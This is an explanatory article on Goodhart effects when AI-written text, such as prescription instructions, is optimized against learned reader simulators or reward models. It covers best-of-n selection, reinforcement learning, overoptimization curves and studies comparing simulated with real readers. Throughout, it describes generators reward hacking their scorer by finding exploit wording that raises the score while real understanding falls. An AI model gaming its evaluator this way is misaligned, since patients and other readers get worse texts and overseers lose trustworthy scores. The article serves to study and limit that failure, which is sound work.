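# Goodhart effects when AI text is optimized against a learned reader simulator

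## What a reader simulator is and how text gets optimized against it

A learned reader simulator is a model that predicts how a person will respond to a text, such as whether they will understand it, believe it, like it or act on it. Most simulators today are large language models, the same kind of AI system that writes the text. Developers use them in place of human readers because they cost little and respond in seconds. But simulators make mistakes, and a developer who uses a simulator's scores to choose or improve a text can end up with one that scores well because of those mistakes. The score then rises while real readers gain nothing or are worse off. This is called a Goodhart effect, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

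Suppose a clinic has an AI model write take-home prescription instructions. The first draft reads "Take two tablets twice daily." A second model, prompted to play a patient with little schooling, reads the draft and answers questions about how many tablets it would take at one time, how many it would take in a day, and whether it would take any precautions. If an answer is wrong, the first model rewrites the draft and the second model is tested again. This repeats until the simulated patient answers every question correctly, and the clinic prints the draft that passed.

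The case is invented, but researchers have built its parts. In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, three language models wrote medication instructions and 62 health professionals assessed them. The questions in the case come from a 2018 pilot trial by McManus and colleagues. As the systematic review *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions* describes it, 76 hospital in-patients answered the questions about five drugs, then sorted the drugs into a 24-hour dosing box. In *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) simulated patients by prompting GPT-4 to answer ten questions about hospital discharge summaries as a person of a given background would. They also put the same questions to 96 people.

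Four terms follow from the case. The model that writes the instructions is the generator, and the simulated patient is the simulator. The simulator score is the number or verdict that the simulator's answers earn for a draft. The real-reader outcome is what happens when actual patients read the sheet: how many questions they answer correctly, say, or how many tablets they put in the box. (A fifth term, the base distribution, covers the drafts that the generator would write with no simulator involved.)

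The clinic cares about the outcome for real readers, but its loop never measures it. A language model trained on a great deal of medical text containing "twice daily" will probably interpret two tablets twice daily as four tablets a day, but a patient may take one in the morning and one at night. Such misreadings are common. *Prescription Drug Labeling Medication Errors* cites a study in which 46% of adults misunderstood at least one prescription label. Obviously clearer wording does not always help. McManus and colleagues compared "Take two twice daily" with labels that spelled out the morning and evening doses, and found no statistically significant overall difference in how patients spread their medicines over the day, though the trial was small.

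### Kinds of simulator

A role-playing simulator is a general language model prompted to act as a reader, without training on human responses. *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to test AI systems that explain hospital discharge plans. The simulated patient is a Llama model whose prompt sets its personality (anxious or distrustful, for example), education, health literacy and memory. After the conversation, it answers six open questions, and a separate model marks each answer as correct, partly correct or wrong. Before the questions start, the researchers delete the patient's diagnosis and treatments from the prompt so that the simulator has to rely on the conversation, though it can still draw on Llama's general medical knowledge. The researchers describe the resulting score as a proxy, "not a measure of real patient learning".

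A fitted simulator is a model trained on recorded human responses or messages. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) built a role-playing simulator and a fitted one from the same base model. They made the role-playing simulator by prompting the model to act as a human user, and the fitted one by training the model on user messages from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) goes further by using a training reward for responses that are hard to tell from those of a particular real user.

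Some simulators fall between prompted and fitted ones. In *KnowledgeGain*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) only prompt their simulated reader of science news, but they adjust its settings until its mix of correct answers, wrong answers and "I do not know" resembles that of 30 undergraduates. Human data helps a simulator only in the situations it covers. Suh and colleagues fitted their simulator to WildChat, a collection of conversations with two OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024, which contains no reactions to newer assistants.

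Simulators also differ in what they predict. The best-known relative of the reader simulator is the reward model, which predicts approval. Developers train it on people's ratings or comparisons of texts and then use it to score new ones. Readers can approve of a text without understanding it. In *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations*, simplified texts made lay readers feel that they understood more, but the study leaves it to later work to test whether they knew more. A simulated patient who takes a comprehension test is supposed to predict understanding. The simulator in *KnowledgeGain* also predicts belief in a limited sense, since wrong answers count separately from admissions of ignorance. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulate customers who choose between sales pitches and voters who choose between campaign messages, and these choices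 stand for actions.

The score often depends on more than one model. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, distinguish between a simulator's two jobs, producing the user's side of a conversation and evaluating the result. Suh and colleagues use other language models as judges for the second job. A text can then earn an undeserved score because of an error in either the simulated reader or the judge.

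### Three ways to optimize text against a simulator

The lightest use of a simulator is as a single pass-or-fail filter. The generator writes one draft, the simulator checks it, and a draft that fails is sent to a human or discarded. *DischargeBench* filters whole systems this way, and a good result only qualifies a system for a trial with human evaluators. The pressure a filter applies depends on the share of drafts it rejects. Rejecting one draft in ten barely changes what gets printed, but rejecting 49 in 50 selects about as strongly as choosing the best of fifty drafts.

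The next step up is best-of-n, in which the generator writes n drafts and the developer keeps the one with the highest simulator score. The clinic's rewriting loop is similar, but it can optimize harder against the simulator because the generator finds out which question went wrong and can change that part. Even without such feedback, repeated attempts weaken the check. If the simulated patient wrongly passes one bad draft in twenty, there is a 64% chance that at least one of twenty independent bad drafts will pass.

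The heaviest pressure comes from reinforcement learning, which uses the score as a reward and trains the generator to increase it. In *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health*, Jang, Tran and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model this way. The model talked a simulated patient through a discharge note, the patient (GPT-4o-mini) took a comprehension test, and the test result fed into the reward. Anything the generator learns about scoring well with the simulator stays in its weights and shapes every later text, including texts that no simulator will check. El and Zou use a method between best-of-n and full reinforcement learning. The generator writes two messages, twenty simulated people choose between them, and the researchers train the generator on the winner.

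### Goodhart's law

Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once someone relies on it to steer the thing it describes. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, make the idea more exact. They write G(s) for the true goal in a state s and M(s) for the proxy, and they let a decision-maker, who cannot see G, admit only states where M(s) is at least some threshold c. For the clinic, s is a draft, G(s) is how well patients understand it, M(s) is the simulator score and c is the pass mark. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimization breaks the statistical relationship between M and G, which can happen in four ways:

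- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise, so a high score partly reflects lucky noise. Patients will understand the best-scoring draft of fifty less well than its score suggests.
- Extremal: selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. A simulator that matched people on ordinary leaflets gives full marks to a sheet that states the dose nine times, and real patients stop reading.
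- Causal: someone changes a feature that went along with the goal but did not produce it. Careful writers tend to use short sentences, so the simulator favours them, and the generator chops a muddled text into short muddled sentences.
- Adversarial: another party with different goals exploits the proxy. A seller who wants repeat orders tunes the sheet to the simulator's questions and buries the reasons to stop taking the drug.

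The four effects differ widely in how much harm they do. Regressional effects occur with any imperfect measure, but they are mild in the simplest model, where the noise is normally distributed. A higher score still means a better draft on average, though the improvement is smaller than the score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this variant the easiest to beat, since a developer can discount the score by the expected amount of noise. Extremal effects are harder to predict because the change can be abrupt. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if a proxy's extreme errors are common enough relative to extreme values of the goal, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. At that stage, called overoptimization, further optimization raises the simulator score but worsens the outcome for real readers.

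Among Goodhart effects, adversarial ones have the least evidence from early experiments on reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) leaves them out because, it says, the models of the time were too weak for adversarial strategies. It also warns that its results may no longer hold for stronger models.

### Why a safety check would contain a reader

Most researchers who use simulators do so to reduce costs. Soós and colleagues note that testing every generated article on people would be too expensive, and Suh and colleagues add that simulation spares people from contact with half-trained systems. A proposal for AI safety gives a more ambitious reason.

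*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, like those for aircraft and nuclear plants. In its design, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The design needs a world model because safety usually depends on outcomes. Whether a sentence is harmful depends on what happens after someone reads it. The paper gives the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, where a robust formal version of the rule would need a very detailed world model.

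When the output is text, the world model has to include a reader. The clinic's specification might be that no patient takes more than four tablets a day, and checking whether the sheet meets it requires some account of how patients read. The reader is easy to leave out. One of the paper's examples is an agent that gives medical advice, and the world model listed for it covers the human body and environmental factors but not the person who has to understand the advice before it can affect the body.

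Dalrymple and colleagues would rate a learned simulator, the obvious candidate for the missing part, as a weak world model. Their scale runs from Level 0 (no world model) to Level 5, and they put a "trained black-box world simulator" at Level 1. They also doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and open to inspection. They suggest that the world model instead contain a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the verifier check them all. The clinic's sheet would pass only if it were safe for every reader in the set, including one who takes "twice daily" to mean one tablet in the morning and one at night. This is a stricter test than using a single simulated patient, but it still misses any misreading that nobody thought to include.

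They also give a rule for an imperfect world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system that is provably safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1% and there are fifty steps, this lower bound is about 60%. For text, ε is hard to know. A developer can measure how often the simulator errs on ordinary drafts, but optimization selects for drafts on which it errs, so the measured rate is not a bound for optimized drafts.

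### Two separate failures

The failures described so far occur only when text is optimized against the simulator. The simulator's errors are scattered across the texts it might score. Most ordinary drafts don't trigger them, but selection or training finds the ones that do. Selecting from fewer drafts or training less makes this less likely.

The generator and the simulator can also have a shared blind spot, an error that both models make. Suppose both treat "take on an empty stomach" as a clear instruction to leave some hours between food and the tablet, while many patients think it means "take before breakfast" and then eat at once. The generator writes the phrase in its first draft and the simulator accepts it. Selection among drafts didn't cause this error, so generating only one draft wouldn't prevent it. Shared blind spots are more likely when the two models come from the same family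 or learned from the same data. The discharge chatbot of Jang, Tran and colleagues was susceptible to them because GPT-4o-mini wrote the synthetic discharge notes and the test questions used in training, played the patient, and later graded the chatbot's conversations.

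## Calculating how selection inflates a simulator's score

When a draft is picked for having the highest simulator score, that score tends to be too high, even if the simulator's errors average out to zero. This is the regressional effect. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes it in decision analysis. An analyst who estimates the value of several options and always recommends the one with the highest estimate should expect that option to be worth less than estimated, on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

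In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option overestimates its value by 0.85 on average. With ten options, the average overestimate grows to 1.54.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof for any unbiased estimates. The proof compares the option with the highest estimate (the winner) to the option that is truly best. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. The best option's overestimate averages zero, because its estimate is unbiased and which option is best doesn't depend on the errors. The winner's overestimate therefore averages zero or more.

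Real differences between the options shrink the disappointment. If the three true values lie one standard deviation apart, it falls from 0.85 to 0.54. (Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the second figure from 0.22 after a reader found a fault in their simulation.) Errors common to all the options don't add to the disappointment. If a simulator overrates every prescription sheet by the same amount, all the scores are too high, but the same draft still scores highest.

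### Best-of-n with normal errors

For the clinic, let V be a draft's true effect, meaning how much better patients understand it than the average draft. Let E be the simulator's error and S = V + E the score. Assume that V and E are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The result of best-of-n then takes three steps to work out:

- The variances add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.
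- The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.766. Multiplied by 1.41, this gives an expected top score of 2.50.
- Among drafts with a given score s, the average true effect is s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)), which here is s/2. The selected draft therefore has an expected true effect of 1.25.

Picking the best of 16 drafts gives a predicted gain of 2.50 and an actual gain of 1.25, on average. For 1,000 drafts, the average highest draw is 3.241, so the predicted gain is 4.58 and the actual gain is 2.29. The simulator overstates the gain by a factor of two in both cases, but drawing more drafts never makes the expected result worse. Each extra draft does help less than the one before, and going from 16 drafts to 1,000 less than doubles the gain.

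When the simulator is less accurate, a smaller share of the winning score reflects a true effect. If the simulator's errors have twice the standard deviation of the true effects, the share falls to one fifth, so the best of 16 candidates has an expected score of 3.95 but an expected true effect of 0.79. A developer who knows the two variances can correct for this by multiplying the winning score by the share. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian form of this correction, which combines each estimate with a prior estimate of the option's value. Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions would come from.

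### Adding a rare exploit

Now suppose that one draft in 1,000 is an exploit, meaning it contains wording that the simulator scores far too high. An exploit scores 7, but its true effect is −2, so patients understand it much less well than an average draft. The other 999 are as before. A score of 7 is almost five standard deviations above the average of the ordinary drafts, so an exploit almost always gets the highest score in its batch.

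The chance that a batch of 16 contains at least one exploit is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%. The expected true gain is then 0.984 × 1.25 + 0.016 × (−2), which is about 1.20. For the score, the same sum with 2.50 and 7 gives about 2.57. Larger batches work the same way:

| Drafts | Chance of an exploit | Score without exploits | True gain without exploits | Score with exploits | True gain with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
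| 16 | 1.6% | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.57 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.88 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 4.58 | 2.29 | 6.11 | −0.42 |

The true gain peaks at about 1.43, with roughly 70 drafts. Beyond about 750 drafts, the clinic would do better to print one at random. The score keeps rising throughout, so nothing in the simulator's output shows when the true gain starts to fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls such a peak the hacking threshold.

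An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the problem. The exploits lower the correlation between score and true effect only from 0.71 to 0.69, and a test on 200 random drafts has an 18% chance of including an exploit. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about reward models in general, noting that developers judge them by averages over all kinds of answers, while best-of-n depends on the top of the ranking. With 64 drafts, the winner comes from the top 1% of the base distribution almost half the time.

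### Why the tail of the error matters

A very high score can come from a very good draft or a very large error, and which is more likely depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If true effects and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, the most likely explanation for a score of 10 is a true effect of 5 and an error of 5. This even split is about 70 billion times as likely as an average draft with an error of 10. If true effects are still normal but the probability of an error falls with the fourth power of its size, the average draft with an error of 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as the even split, and the high score is almost no evidence of quality.

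A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider selecting only texts that score above a threshold, when errors are independent of true effects. They prove that if the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed compared with the true effects, the average true effect of the selected texts falls back to the average for all texts as the threshold rises. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", because the selection then achieves nothing. If the errors are light-tailed, as normal errors are, and the true effect has no upper limit, the average true effect of the selected texts grows without limit as the threshold rises.

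Gui and colleagues work out the equivalent for best-of-n when the true effect has a maximum. With normal errors, the true effect of the selected draft approaches that maximum as the number of drafts grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, it levels off between the base average and the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the base average, so if some smaller number of drafts beat that average, there is a best number of drafts.

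But the decline may not appear until the pool of drafts is large. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with up to 512 drafts, the heaviest-tailed errors produced a clear decline at every level of accuracy they tried, while results with a milder heavy tail were still improving at 512. The theory puts both kinds of error in the same class, so results with the milder tail must eventually decline too. Gui and colleagues conclude that no finite pool of drafts can show that a larger one is safe. For example, a clinic that has tested best of 100 on patients can't be certain that best of 1,000 is safe.

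If the simulator's errors are independent of draft quality, picking the highest-scoring draft is, on average, no worse than picking at random. In the clinic's example, the selected drafts fall below the base average because the largest errors occur on bad drafts. Gui and colleagues show that even normally distributed errors, which lack heavy tails, can make best-of-n worse than random choice if their spread is greatest among the worst texts.

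It is less clear which case describes real models. Kwa and colleagues used open reward models to score random token sequences and model-written text, and searched for sequences that earned extreme rewards. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and quality explains the declines other researchers have seen. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and reward model on public sets of answers with known correctness, with 32 answers per prompt. Failures in the tail were rare, and all occurred in code generation. This result is encouraging for reward models on tasks with checkable answers, but a simulated patient reading a leaflet is a different kind of predictor.

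### Limits on how common a bad text can become

A developer who doesn't know the shape of the tail can still calculate an upper limit on how often a given fault gets through. If a class of text, such as sheets that leave out the maximum daily dose, makes up a share p of the base distribution, each draft has a chance p of belonging to it. Best-of-n can pick a text from the class only if at least one of the n drafts belongs to it, and the chance of that is at most n × p. Selection can therefore make the class at most n times as common as it was, whatever the simulator's errors.

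The chance that a batch contains at least one such text is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, a slightly tighter limit than n × p. A class that always outscores everything else reaches this limit, and the clinic's exploits nearly do. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula for a single text. If a share F of base drafts score no higher than the text, and no other text ties with it, it wins with probability Fⁿ − (F − p)ⁿ, which is never more than n × p.

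Gui and colleagues use the same reasoning to bound the outcome. Suppose patients take a comprehension test marked from 0 to 100, and the simulator is sound except in the top 0.1% of its ranking. Errors in that range can change the expected mark by at most 1.6 points under best of 16, but by up to 63 points under best of 1,000.

After reinforcement learning there is no n to count, and the usual measure is the KL divergence. For each text, take the logarithm of its probability after training divided by its probability in the base distribution, then average this over the texts that the trained generator writes. The result, K, is 0 if nothing has changed. A standard lemma, which *Notes on Hydrodynamic Limits and Related Topics* (2026) calls the entropy inequality, says that a class with base probability p then has a probability of at most

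(K + log 2) / log(1 + 1/p).

The proof uses the fact that, for any function f of the text, the average of f after training is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of eᶠ before training. Let f equal log(1 + 1/p) for texts in the class and 0 for all others. The average of eᶠ before training is then (1 − p) + p(1 + 1/p) = 2. The average of f after training is the class's new probability times log(1 + 1/p), so the new probability is at most (K + log 2) / log(1 + 1/p).

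For p = 0.001 the denominator is 6.91. The class can then make up at most 25% of the output if K is 1 nat, and at most 53% if K is 3 nats. The limit reaches 100% at about 6.2 nats, so it is useless for larger K. It is also loose when K is small. With no training, K is 0 and the limit is 10%, but the true figure is 0.1%.

Best-of-n has a KL divergence too, usually given as log n − (n − 1)/n. This allows a comparison of the limits for a class with p = 0.001:

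| Drafts | KL divergence (nats) | Limit from n × p | Limit from 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ | Limit from KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 37% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 10% | 9.5% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 100% | 63% | 96% |

The simple limit stops being informative at n = 1/p, here 1,000 drafts. The KL limit is much weaker throughout because K measures only how far the texts have moved, not where they went. If the bad class is a thousand times rarer, the best-of-n limit falls by a factor of about a thousand, but the KL limit only halves.

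The weakness of the KL limit can also matter in practice, because a small K doesn't guarantee that exploits are rare. Reinforcement learning often maximizes the score minus a penalty on KL divergence. The ideal solution multiplies each text's base probability by e^(λ × score), where λ is larger when the penalty is weaker, and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the clinic's drafts, if λ is chosen so that K is 1.84 nats, the same as for best of 16, about 25% of the output is exploits, compared with 1.6% under best of 16. The expected score is higher, at 3.2, but the true gain is only 0.23 instead of 1.20. Real training won't reach the ideal solution exactly.

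Kwa and colleagues show that if the scores have a heavy enough tail, a generator can reach any average score at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, while nearly all of its texts stay as they were. For example, if one text in a billion scores above 1,000, raising the share of such texts to 0.2% increases the average score by at least 2, at a KL divergence of only about 0.03 nats.

Anyone applying these limits needs to watch a few details:

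- The n-times limit assumes that the drafts are independent samples from the base distribution. It doesn't cover the clinic's rewriting loop.
- K must refer to whole texts. If a training log gives 0.03 nats per token, a sheet of 200 tokens is at 6 nats, where the KL limit for p = 0.001 is already 97%.
- The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n is itself an upper limit. Beirami and colleagues disproved the common claim that it is exact. For a generator with only two equally likely outputs, the true value never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), while the formula grows forever. It is close when the generator hardly ever writes the same draft twice.
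- Somebody has to know p. If people read 3,000 base drafts and find no example of a fault, they can be about 95% confident that p is below 0.001. They can do this only for faults they are able to recognize, and the simulator can't do the reading for them.

### Measuring the decline with a model in place of people

The calculations above assume a shape for the errors. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens with actual language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of people. Smaller reward models, the proxies, learned from about 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. The researchers then optimized answers against a proxy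 and checked the results with the gold model.

The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the results:

- Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The fitted values α and β describe how quickly the gold score rises at first and how strongly it then declines. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly, reaching zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods, since reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence for the same improvement. They chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

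Independent normal errors can't explain these declines, because they never reverse the gain. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β term to extremal effects, since optimization moves the answers away from the texts the proxy was trained on. In one example, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which scored far higher than "A sponge" on the proxy and far lower on the gold model.

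Larger proxies withstood optimization better. The coefficients changed smoothly from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, so the researchers could predict the peak gold score for a given proxy size. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because its answers were better to begin with, but both generators' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

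Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They model optimization as choosing among answers with independent, normally distributed gold scores, using what M comparisons reveal about them. The expected gain over the base distribution is then at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2qM)}),

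where σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores and q is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Whichever is smaller, the KL divergence or the logarithm of the amount of data, sets the limit. This holds however cleverly anyone trains the proxy.

The amount of data, M, can now guide how hard to optimize. The amount of optimization, K, should grow roughly in step with log M. Optimizing less leaves possible gains unused, while optimizing more can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Extra data also helps little. M ranged from 600 to 300,000 in the experiments, and the square root of log M grows by only 40% across that five-hundredfold increase.

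They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they took the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. These peaks closely followed the square root of log M, with R² between about 0.95 and 0.99. Growth in proportion to M or its square root fitted far worse. Log M fitted almost as well, and for the smallest proxy the two fits couldn't be told apart, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this particular formula. The theory limits the gain but doesn't predict how much the gold score falls once optimization goes too far.

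For a fitted simulator, the number of human responses it learned from can roughly serve as M in the formula, but a role-playing simulator has no comparable number to use.

A larger problem with both studies is that the gold standard is itself a model. In the riddle example, the best of 30,000 answers described a pothole as "a structural vulnerability", and the gold model scored it above "A sponge", though most people would not. When a proxy and a gold model share an error like this, optimizing for it raises both scores and looks like an improvement. The measured decline includes only errors on which the two models disagree, so human readers could be worse off well before the gold score peaks. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to real settings. Aouad and colleagues took their gold model and their proxies from different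 families, which should reduce the overlap, but they too leave testing with human preferences to future work.

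## Finding the errors that optimized text can exploit

Before optimizing text against a simulator, a developer can give the simulator and human readers the same texts and questions and compare their answers. Looking for one kind of error at a time helps, because each kind rewards a different sort of text.

### Simulated readers who are too cooperative and too positive

Zhou and colleagues compared 31 customer simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a test for AI customer-service agents. Each of its 165 tasks gives a customer a goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and an AI agent tries to help while following the company's rules. A language model normally plays the customer. In this study, people also played the part, with the same agent.

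The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. The simulated customers tended to give all their details at once and to politely try another approach when something went wrong, whereas people complained. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. Only 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% for people.

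Zhou and colleagues combine these differences into an index from 0 to 100, the average of six scores. Four cover behaviour, one covers how often the agent succeeds, and one covers ratings of the agent. The score for each behavioural measure is twice the smaller of the human and simulated values, divided by their sum. For GPT-4o's politeness, this is 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or 48 out of 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

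The simulators also rated the agent too highly. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, and its overall quality by 18%. GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people in judging whether the agent had completed the task.

Optimizing text against a simulated reader that is never impatient, vague or confused brings no reward for helping people who are. If a clinic's simulated patient reads every line, a medication sheet can pass even if it gives the maximum daily dose only in the last paragraph, where an impatient patient may miss it.

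One way to check for this error is to give the simulator deliberately bad input. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected conversations between people and two AI shopping assistants, one helpful and one designed to misread requests and return poor search results. The participants didn't know which one they had. Meshi and Goldman (2026) report in a Google Research article of the same name that a prompted simulator stayed unnaturally polite and patient with the bad assistant, while people became frustrated. The clinic could run a similar check by giving its simulated patient a sheet with confusing doses and seeing whether the score drops as much as real patients' understanding does.

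A simulator that is too competent causes a similar problem to one that is too patient. Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) studied simulated users of conversational search engines in *AUTOSIM*. Their prompted simulator averaged 37.5 words per message, while real users averaged 12.8, and its fuller requests found better results. On turns where real users found nothing relevant, the simulator found a relevant passage 57% of the time. Where real users' queries found little, it overestimated search quality by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulator was therefore most misleading where the search engine served people worst, and this pattern of error does the most damage when a simulator is used to select outputs.

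Prompting the simulator to behave more like a person has limited benefit. A prompt asking for short messages reduced the overestimate only to 0.087, while fine-tuning on real users' messages reduced it to 0.014, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Zhou and colleagues wrote a new prompt for GPT-5-mini based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some behaviours moved closer to people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

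But fitted simulators are not always better. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human behaviour had index values between 46.9 and 67.2 on τ-bench, all below the best prompted models. None had been trained on the study's human conversations. Choosing a more capable general model doesn't reliably help either, since Zhou and colleagues found no dependable link outside the GPT series between a model's general ability and its faithfulness as a simulated user.

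### Exaggerated reactions

A simulator can also react in the right direction but far too strongly. Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, tested messages meant to encourage environmentally friendly behaviour. Participants read a fixed statement or chatted with an AI for up to five rounds, and answered questions before and after. The analysis covered 1,129 American adults, 1,129 simulated copies with the same traits as those adults, and 1,200 personas with invented traits. The average changes, on scales from 0 to 1, were:

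| Measure | People | Simulated copies | Invented personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policy | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.101 |
| Intention to act | 0.007 | 0.107 | 0.187 |
| Sustainable consumption | 0.017 | 0.139 | 0.246 |

The simulated copies changed their answers between about 3.5 and 16 times as much as the people they copied, and the invented personas changed theirs even more. The simulated participants also changed their answers about how much single-use plastic they used, by around a fifth of the scale, while people's answers stayed the same. A short chat can't change past habits. Doudkin and colleagues suspect that the models tend to give socially desirable answers.

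The researchers chose the four persuasion strategies in this study by comparing seven in 15,000 simulated interactions and keeping the four that worked best. These four had almost no statistically significant effects on people. The researchers didn't test the other three on people, so nobody knows whether they would have done worse.

If a simulator exaggerated every reaction by the same factor, it would distort only decisions that depend on the size of an effect, such as whether a campaign is worth its cost. Some researchers therefore propose using simulators only to rank options. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that such rankings are coarser than they look, and that only comparison with human data can show by how much.

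The exaggeration appears to be uneven. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that some models reproduced the direction of an experiment's effects, but did not reliably reproduce their size or how much they varied between groups. In the persuasion study, people's average support for climate policy after each strategy correlated at −0.91 with that of invented personas. With only four strategies, this could easily be chance (p = 0.09), but it gives no reason to trust the simulated ranking.

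Exaggeration can also reverse a practical conclusion. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested whether an AI system could learn a user's preferred summary style. The system summarized a Wikipedia article, the user edited the summary to suit an audience such as children watching television, and the system used the edits when writing the next summary. Less editing by the user indicated better performance by the system.

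When GPT-4o simulated the user, two learning methods beat a baseline without learning after a single edited example, then stopped improving. With 30 people, one method brought no significant improvement. The other brought a significant improvement only in a group of eight who all seemed to be just deleting sentences. Gröner and Chiou conclude that neither method helped, which contradicts the simulation's results.

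The simulated user was easier to learn from because its edits were more extreme and more consistent. Its summaries for children averaged 157 tokens and scored 76.8 on a standard readability formula, compared with 88 tokens and 63.6 for people's summaries. A generator could get high ratings from such a simulated user by exaggerating the features of writing for children. The human sample was small, though, and the researchers excluded 34 of the 64 people who finished, for working too fast or for leaving the first summary unchanged.

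### Wrong rankings of real texts

Best-of-n needs a simulator that ranks texts correctly, and we can check this against old A/B tests. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of something to different users and compares the results. The news site Upworthy tested headlines this way, and an archive of its tests is public.

*Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) compared a simulated panel of ten demographic personas with a simulated generic reader that had no persona, using 190 Upworthy tests with a clear winner. Each simulated audience gave every headline 30 scores for how likely the audience was to click.

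| Model | Audience | Picked the winning headline | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Persona panel | 39.1% | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Generic reader | 54.8% | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1 | Persona panel | 42.0% | 0.09 |
| GPT-4.1 | Generic reader | 61.7% | 0.35 |

In a larger set of Upworthy tests, picking at random would have found the winner about 30% of the time. The rank correlation is Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for a random one. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.08 means 54% of headline pairs were in the right order, and 0.34 means 67%. A developer who used the panel would have chosen worse headlines, even though the panel may look more like a real audience.

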